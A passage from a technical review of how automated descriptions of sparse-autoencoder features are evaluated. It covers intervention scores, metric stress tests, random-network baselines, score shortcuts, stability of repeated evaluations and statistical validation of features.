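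To describe effects, the team amplified a feature on ten prompts and showed the explainer which next tokens became more likely. To score a description, they let the model continue 30 other prompts by up to eight tokens, with and without the intervention. A second language model then estimated how likely the description was, given each text. The intervention score is

$$S=\mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\mathbb{E}_{i\sim G_I(x)}\big[\log p(z\mid i)\big]-\mathbb{E}_{g\sim G(x)}\big[\log p(z\mid g)\big]\Big]$$

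where $x$ is a prompt, $z$ is the description, $i$ is text generated with the intervention and $g$ is text generated without it. If the scorer gives "reputation" a probability of 0.02 after the changed text and 0.01 after the normal text, that prompt contributes log 2, or about 0.69. If the intervention makes the description no more likely, the contribution is zero.

A strong enough intervention makes the model repeat the same few words, which are easy to describe regardless of what the feature normally does. The team therefore compared features only at equal intervention strength, measured by how much the intervention changed the model's next-token probabilities.

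Real features scored higher than features of an untrained autoencoder, and higher than real features with shuffled descriptions. Across features, the intervention score was slightly negatively correlated with the fuzzing score. Features that were harder to describe by their inputs were, on average, a little easier to describe by their effects. The two scores applied to different descriptions of each feature, one based on inputs and one on effects, so the result doesn't show that good input descriptions predict effects poorly.

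In *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025) tested descriptions on both inputs and outputs. They introduced two methods that describe a feature by its effect on the output, and compared them with the usual method based on top-activating examples. A combination of all three did best on both tests. The output-based descriptions were often more abstract versions of the input-based ones, and sometimes the two together suggested a meaning that neither suggested alone.

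Puri and colleagues (2025), in *FADE*, use four measures, because they found that methods relying on a single measure, such as simulation, often give incomplete or misleading descriptions. Boggust, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Semantic Regexes*, compute the four as follows:

| Measure | What the test compares |
|---|---|
| Clarity | The unit's activations on texts that a language model writes to fit the description, and on random texts |
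| Responsiveness | The unit's activations on existing texts that fit the description, and on those that don't |
| Purity | How far the texts that fit the description come first when all texts are ranked by activation |
| Faithfulness | How often the description fits text the model generates with the unit amplified, and with it switched off |

Purity is the average precision of the ranking. If the first and third of four texts fit the description, the share of texts up to that point that fit is 1 at the first and 2/3 at the third, and purity is their average, 0.83. Despite its name, average precision is closer to recall as defined earlier, because it falls when the unit is strongly active on texts that don't fit. On a mix of activating and random texts, the invented "2000 and 2001" description would have high purity, because everything that activates the neuron fits and few of the random texts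 contain "2001". Its clarity would be only about 0.5 out of 1, because the neuron would be inactive on half of the texts written to fit it.

Even a successful intervention is limited evidence for a description. Lamsiyah and colleagues discuss a case in which an intervention changed a model's answer through a route the model didn't use before. A description of that effect would be useful for steering the model, but wrong about how it normally works.

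### Are the descriptions too vague to test?

All these tests assume that we can tell whether a text fits a description. Huang and colleagues doubt that English is precise enough for this. One of OpenAI's descriptions is "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods", which doesn't make clear whether the neuron should be active on question marks. More than 30 percent of the descriptions contain "related to", as in "pizza and related food items", which could mean the ingredients of pizza or all Italian food. The reader of an automated description can't ask what it means, as they could in a conversation. A restricted form of English might help, but readers would need training to use it, so Huang and colleagues suggest that an existing formal language, such as a programming language, may be better.

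Boggust and colleagues built a language for the purpose, modeled on the regular expressions that programmers use to search text. Its basic elements are the symbol (an exact string), the lexeme (a word in any of its forms) and the field (a category of meaning, such as colors). Writers can combine these elements, make them optional or limit them to a context. For example, `[:lexeme expect:][:symbol to:]` covers "expect to", "expected to" and other forms of the verb followed by "to".

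On features from GPT-2 Small and Gemma 2 2B, descriptions in the structured language were about as accurate as English ones. Their median length was 41 characters, compared with 55 for OpenAI's method and 139 for EleutherAI's. When the explainer described the same feature again from different examples, it produced an identical description 34 percent of the time, compared with 12 percent for OpenAI's method and never for EleutherAI's. Counting identical descriptions favors the structured language, since two English descriptions can mean the same thing in different words.

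The team also asked 24 AI experts to read descriptions of 12 features and write three phrases that would activate each feature and one near miss that wouldn't. For 9 of the 12, the experts did as well or better with the structured descriptions than with the English ones. For a feature active on times followed by "p.m.", everyone who saw the structured description included "p.m.", while one person who read the English description thought the feature covered any time in the evening. The participants had only a short introduction to the language and one example, which suggests that readers need little training. But the study was small, and the team chose features that already had accurate descriptions of both kinds.

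The language removes only some of the vagueness. A program can check a symbol exactly, but someone still has to judge what belongs to a field. For example, `[:field musician:]` describes a feature that is active on famous musicians such as Taylor Swift, but a reader could reasonably expect the feature to be active on "guitarist". Highly polysemantic features also remain a problem, because their descriptions can become long lists of unrelated symbols.

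## Checking whether the scores measure the descriptions

Researchers use scores to choose between descriptions of a unit and to compare sparse autoencoders, so a faulty score can mislead them in both tasks. Five studies from 2025 and 2026 tested the scores by damaging correct answers, randomizing the subject model, ignoring the description, repeating the evaluation and counting how many features share a description.

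### Damaging the labels on purpose

In *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen and colleagues compared 18 metrics, or ways of computing a score. For each unit, they took the correct or best-fitting concept and a list of the inputs that contain it, then changed the list in two separate tests. The missing labels test removes a random half of the inputs, which imitates a description that is too narrow, such as "dog" for a neuron that responds to pets. The extra labels test adds random inputs until the list is twice as long, which imitates a description that is too broad, such as "animal" for the same neuron.

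A metric passed if the damage lowered its score by more than 0.001, on a scale from 0 to 1, for over 90 percent of units. The team tested the metrics on real units from image and language models and on simulated units that match a concept perfectly. The five metrics that passed were correlation, cosine similarity (correlation without subtracting the averages), F1, IoU and AUPRC. IoU is the number of inputs that both fit the description and activate the unit, divided by the number that do either. AUPRC summarizes precision and recall over all possible cutoffs.

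The first two columns below give the share of real units for which the score fell. The last column shows how consistently each metric ranked correct descriptions above incorrect ones (1 is perfect) in a second check, on neurons whose function the team already knew.

| Metric | Missing labels | Extra labels | Known neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation | 99% | 100% | 0.88 |
| Cosine similarity | 99% | 99% | 0.87 |
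| AUPRC | 96% | 99% | 0.84 |
| F1 and IoU | 94% | 100% | 0.81 |
| Precision | 46% | 100% | 0.80 |
| AUC | 95% | 59% | 0.77 |
| Recall | 99% | 0% | 0.67 |
| Correlation, top-and-random sampling | 88% | 60% | 0.66 |

Most failures come from rare concepts. Suppose a unit is active on 10 of 10,000 passages, and a description fits those 10 and 10 others. Half of the passages that fit are mistakes, so F1 falls from 1 to 0.67 and correlation falls to 0.71. But accuracy stays at 0.999, because the description is right about the 9,980 passages that neither fit it nor activate the unit. AUC, the chance that a random activating passage ranks above a random inactive one, is 0.9995. This is the normal case for SAE features, because they are active on so little text. For simulated units active on more than 10 percent of inputs, every metric except recall passed the extra labels test.

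Correlation passes the test on a uniform sample but fails on OpenAI's mixture of top-activating and random inputs. It fails because the random inputs seldom include one that the description gets wrong, as with the invented "2000 and 2001" neuron. Oikarinen and colleagues think this explains why Huang and colleagues found low F1 scores for descriptions that OpenAI had scored highly.

OpenAI needed the mixture because random text may never activate a unit, but the importance sampling in the team's crowdsourcing study solves that problem without the bias.

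Replacing the random additions with real broader concepts, which may be closer to the mistakes that explainers make, gave almost identical results. Passing is easy, since a score drop of just over 0.001 is enough, and the team describes it as necessary but not sufficient. The tests also don't fully predict how useful a metric is. For example, precision fails the missing-labels test badly but does almost as well as F1 on known neurons.

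### Describing a model that has learned nothing

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia language models of 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on versions of the same models with random weights. In one version, they replaced every weight with random noise of the same average size and spread. In another, they kept the trained embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens as they enter the model, and randomized the rest. A third version used the models' weights from before training. Llama 3.1 70B then described 100 features from each autoencoder and performed the fuzzing test.

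In the largest model, the fuzzing scores for the trained and random versions overlapped. Scores were close to chance in a control that used the trained model but gave each token a new random embedding every time it appeared, so that no token had a consistent representation.

Judging by the control, the best reply is that the descriptions of random networks may well be correct. In a randomized network, the word "small" still enters as the same vector each time, and random weights preserve much of this structure. If a vector is a sum of a few active sources, $x = Dz$, then multiplying it by a random matrix $W$ gives $Wx = (WD)z$, a sum of the same sources in new directions. A sparse autoencoder can therefore find them again. One feature in a randomized model was active on the word "small", and its description began with "adjectives describing size". This is roughly right about the text, but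 it gives no information about what the model learned.

Heap and colleagues accept this reply. They don't claim that autoencoders find nothing extra in trained models, only that a high average score doesn't show it. To look for a difference, they measured how widely each feature's activation spreads over different tokens, using entropy:

$$H=-\sum_i p_i\log_2 p_i$$

where $p_i$ is the share of the feature's total activation that falls on token $i$. A feature active only on "small" has an entropy of 0, and one equally active on four words has an entropy of 2. In trained models, entropy rose in later layers, while in randomized models it stayed low. Some features of trained models combined high entropy with a high score, which suggests a real pattern across many words.

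The overlap between scores for trained and randomized models also depends on model size. In smaller models, such as Pythia 70M, the randomized versions scored relatively low, and Bricken and colleagues had found that scores distinguished trained one-layer models from random ones. The overlap was found in a single family of models, so it doesn't show that scores fail this test everywhere. Still, a researcher who wants to attribute a feature to training needs a random network for comparison.

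### Getting a high score without the description

Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, examined 1,001 fuzzing tests stored on Neuronpedia, covering 500 random features of GPT-2 Small. Each test has 20 activating passages and five inactive ones. Neuronpedia cuts the activating passages to 17 tokens around the strongest activation, so the peak is on the ninth token 91.3 percent of the time.

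Chen's rule is to answer yes whenever the ninth token is marked. It uses neither the description nor the words of the passage, yet its balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on activating passages and on inactive ones) was 0.979, compared with 0.838 for the language models given the tests. Another rule, which uses only the number of marks, reached 0.969. Activating passages average 1.9 marks and inactive ones 3.6.

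The first figure depends on marks that Chen had to reconstruct, because Neuronpedia didn't save which tokens it had marked. Chen rebuilt the marks from the software's code and had to infer which version had produced them. If the marks on inactive passages were in random positions instead, the ninth-token rule would score 0.880 and beat the language models on only 523 of the 1,001 tests. The counting rule avoids this problem because the number of marks follows from the stored activations.

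These rules show that the test items give away the answers, but not that language models use the giveaway. For each scorer that Chen examined, the ninth-token rule gives the wrong answer on only 16 items, so only those items can help show whether the scorer follows it. The scorers accepted 9 or 10 of the 11 activating passages whose center was unmarked, and rejected all 5 inactive passages whose center was marked. So they rarely followed the rule, though 16 items is a very small sample. It is less clear whether they use the number of marks. Scorers did somewhat better on features where the counting rule did better, but some features may simply be easier for both.

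Chen also cut passages from ordinary text at random points, which removes the position cue, and had a commercial model called Jev predict activations for 49 features. Jev's average simulation score was 0.331 with the right descriptions and 0.013 with descriptions shuffled among features. Llama 3.1 8B's scores were 0.194 and 0.019. Both scorers were clearly using the descriptions. EleutherAI's control, which used descriptions of random features, supports the same conclusion.

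Jev scored higher on the stored passages, at 0.478, but those passages also differed in length and in the mix of active and inactive text. The ranking of features was similar on both sets, with a Spearman correlation of 0.73, and a test Chen planned in advance didn't show that the cue changed the ranking. On such data, the ranking is therefore easier to trust than the scores themselves. Chen recommends reporting each score alongside the score of the best rule that ignores the description. Chen also proposes giving inactive passages the same pattern of marks as activating ones, but didn't test this.

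### Repeating the evaluation

If a score measures how well a feature can be described, it should stay about the same when someone repeats the evaluation with different passages. Van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, scored features of Pythia 160M and Apertus 8B while changing one part of the procedure at a time. They varied the body of text, the random draw of activating examples, the explainer (Gemini Flash or GPT-4o mini) and the wording of the description. They measured stability with the intraclass correlation:

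$$\mathrm{ICC}=\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{between}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{between}}+\sigma^2_{\text{within}}}$$

The first variance measures how much scores differ between features, and the second measures how much the same feature's score changes between repeats. If these are 0.03 and 0.01, the ICC is 0.75, which the team counts as good. Values below 0.5 are poor. Estimates can fall below zero when repeated scores for one feature differ as much as scores for different features. Each cell gives the ICC for Pythia, then Apertus.

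| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Body of text | 0.03, 0.16 | 0.15, 0.41 | 0.08, 0.02 | 0.12, 0.11 |
| Random draw | −0.02, −0.05 | 0.18, 0.07 | 0.35, 0.16 | −0.01, −0.08 |
| Explainer | 0.57, 0.44 | 0.75, 0.85 | 0.30, 0.13 | 0.48, 0.29 |
| Wording | 0.86, 0.93 | 0.82, 0.93 | 0.24, 0.27 | 0.65, 0.85 |

Fuzzing, which had agreed best with human ratings in EleutherAI's study, was unstable even when only the wording changed. The other scores were mostly stable under rewording but unstable when new examples were drawn. In every case, the four choices together accounted for more of the variance than the type of autoencoder did. For simulation on Pythia, the random draw alone accounted for 59 percent of the variance, and the type of autoencoder for less than 7 percent. The type of autoencoder accounted for at most 11 percent, for detection on Apertus,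 where the body of text accounted for 50 percent.

Some of the variation between bodies of text may be real. A feature for programming syntax should behave differently on Wikipedia and on computer code, so a changed score needn't be an error. But this doesn't explain the differences between the Pile and C4, two large collections of general text. The ten features with the highest simulation scores on one overlapped less than expected by chance with the top ten on the other. The top ten changed about as much between random samples of the same text, even though resampling can't change what a feature is about.

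Much of this was not visible in the average scores. On Pythia, the average detection score stayed between 0.655 and 0.688 across all four bodies of text. Averages over many features may therefore be usable even when the scores of individual features are not.

A low ICC can also occur because most features in a sample are about equally easy to describe. The variance between them is then small, and even modest noise produces a low value. The small share for autoencoders could also mean that the three types tested are about equally good. The study used one scorer and one layer per model, so other setups may be more stable. Van der Ben and colleagues suggest repeating an evaluation over several random draws before comparing autoencoders, and treating the results with caution if the ICC is below 0.5 or the top features overlap less than twice as much as expected by chance.

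### One description for many features

Even an accurate, stable description may not be enough to identify the feature it belongs to. McCann examined 722 features of Gemma 2 2B and Pythia 70M that researchers had labeled by hand. The features had 235 different labels, and 82.1 percent of them shared a label with at least one other feature. The label "plural nouns" covered 101 features in 18 layers. The researchers sometimes noted differences that this label leaves out, such as "algebra contexts" and "scientific contexts".

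Picking out one of 722 features takes $\log_2 722 \approx 9.5$ bits of information. The labels supply about 6.65 bits on average, leaving 2.85 bits, which is like guessing among $2^{2.85} \approx 7$ features.

Detection can't reveal this problem, because it tests each description only against its own feature. McCann proposes a discrimination score that tests each description against similar features too. For a feature *f*, the procedure finds the features most often active on the same texts. For each neighbor *g*, it takes pairs of texts, one that activates only *f* and one that activates only *g*. A judge model uses the description of *f* to estimate how likely each text is to activate *f*. The score is the share of pairs in which the text that activates *f* gets the higher estimate.

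Suppose *f* is active on plural nouns in algebra and *g* on plural nouns in cooking. The description "plural nouns" fits "the two polynomials" and "the two onions" equally well, so the judge has to guess and the score is about 0.5. The description "plural nouns in algebra" should score close to 1. Testing eight neighbors with four pairs each takes 64 estimates per feature, two per pair, compared with 200 in EleutherAI's detection test.

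McCann didn't test the score with a judge model or examine any machine-written descriptions, but expects such descriptions to overlap even more than human labels, because explainers see less evidence and tend to write generic phrases. However, the human labels averaged only three words, and many of the features came from the same area of grammar, which makes shared labels more likely. Machine-written descriptions are often much longer and vary more in wording, so exact matches should be rarer, though descriptions with different wordings can still be equally vague.

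This also weakens McCann's less compute-intensive proposal, which divides a detection score by the number of features with the same label. It would cut a score of 0.95 for "plural nouns" to about 0.009, but an explainer could avoid the penalty by changing one word of the label. The discrimination score doesn't have this weakness. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* already uses half of the idea behind that score in its harder test, which uses texts that activate only a neighbor.

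### Human review and statistical tests

One response to unreliable scores is to bring people back into the evaluation. In *DECODE*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) present a visual tool in which three explainers describe each feature and three metrics score the descriptions. Agreement among them is a rough sign of reliability. An expert then judges whether two similar features divide a single concept arbitrarily, whether the descriptions fit the activating texts, and, if they don't, whether the problem lies with the feature or the explainer.

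Each feature falls into one of five categories: it is well explained, it is noisy, it is part of an arbitrary split, its descriptions miss a surface pattern (such as a shared word ending), or its descriptions miss the context. A noisy feature may require a better autoencoder, while a missed context may require only a better prompt, but a single low score isn't enough to tell which problem a feature has.

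People can't review every feature, so the tool trains classifiers on the expert's first decisions and applies them to the rest. It suggests typical features for review first, then borderline ones, and finally those the classifiers disagree on. Three experts used it in a case study of 16,384 features.

Agreement between explainers is weak evidence by itself because they can share a mistake, as Kim and colleagues acknowledge. Van der Ben and colleagues found that descriptions stayed very similar across repeats even when their scores changed a lot. The human decisions are therefore the main safeguard, but errors in them can spread to thousands of features.

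Another response is to control how often chance produces a finding. If someone tests 1,000 features that have no effect, each with a 5 percent chance of a false positive, about 50 will appear to have an effect. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (2025) points out that the usual ways of validating features don't limit the share of false positives among the reported findings. It uses knockoffs, which are artificial copies of features that preserve their correlations with each other but carry no extra information about the task. A feature counts as a finding only if it clearly outperforms its copy. With a target of 10 percent false positives among the findings, 129 of 512 features passed.

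In *Anytime-Valid Hypothesis Testing for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Validation*, Khera tests features by switching them off. Each comparison of the model's output with and without the feature updates a number called an e-value. If the feature has no effect, the e-value is at most 1 on average, and the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 5 percent. A researcher can therefore check the result after every comparison and stop at any point without raising the error rate.

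Testing many features at once requires a higher threshold. To keep *k* of *K* candidates at an error share of α, each of the *k* must have an e-value of at least $K/(\alpha k)$. Khera tested 89 candidate features in GPT-2 Small on the task of completing sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with the right name. With α at 0.05, Khera kept 6, so each needed an e-value of at least 89 / (0.05 × 6), or about 297. Five of the six already had published interpretations that fit the task. Using knockoffs on the same data yielded no features.

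*Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) applies similar methods to broader claims about how a model works, including when researchers choose later tests based on earlier results. These methods can show that an effect is unlikely to be due to chance. However, Khera's e-values and the knockoffs test features rather than their descriptions, and a feature can matter for a task even if its description is wrong. To test the description the same way, a researcher would have to turn it into predictions that could fail, such as which of two new sentences will activate the feature.
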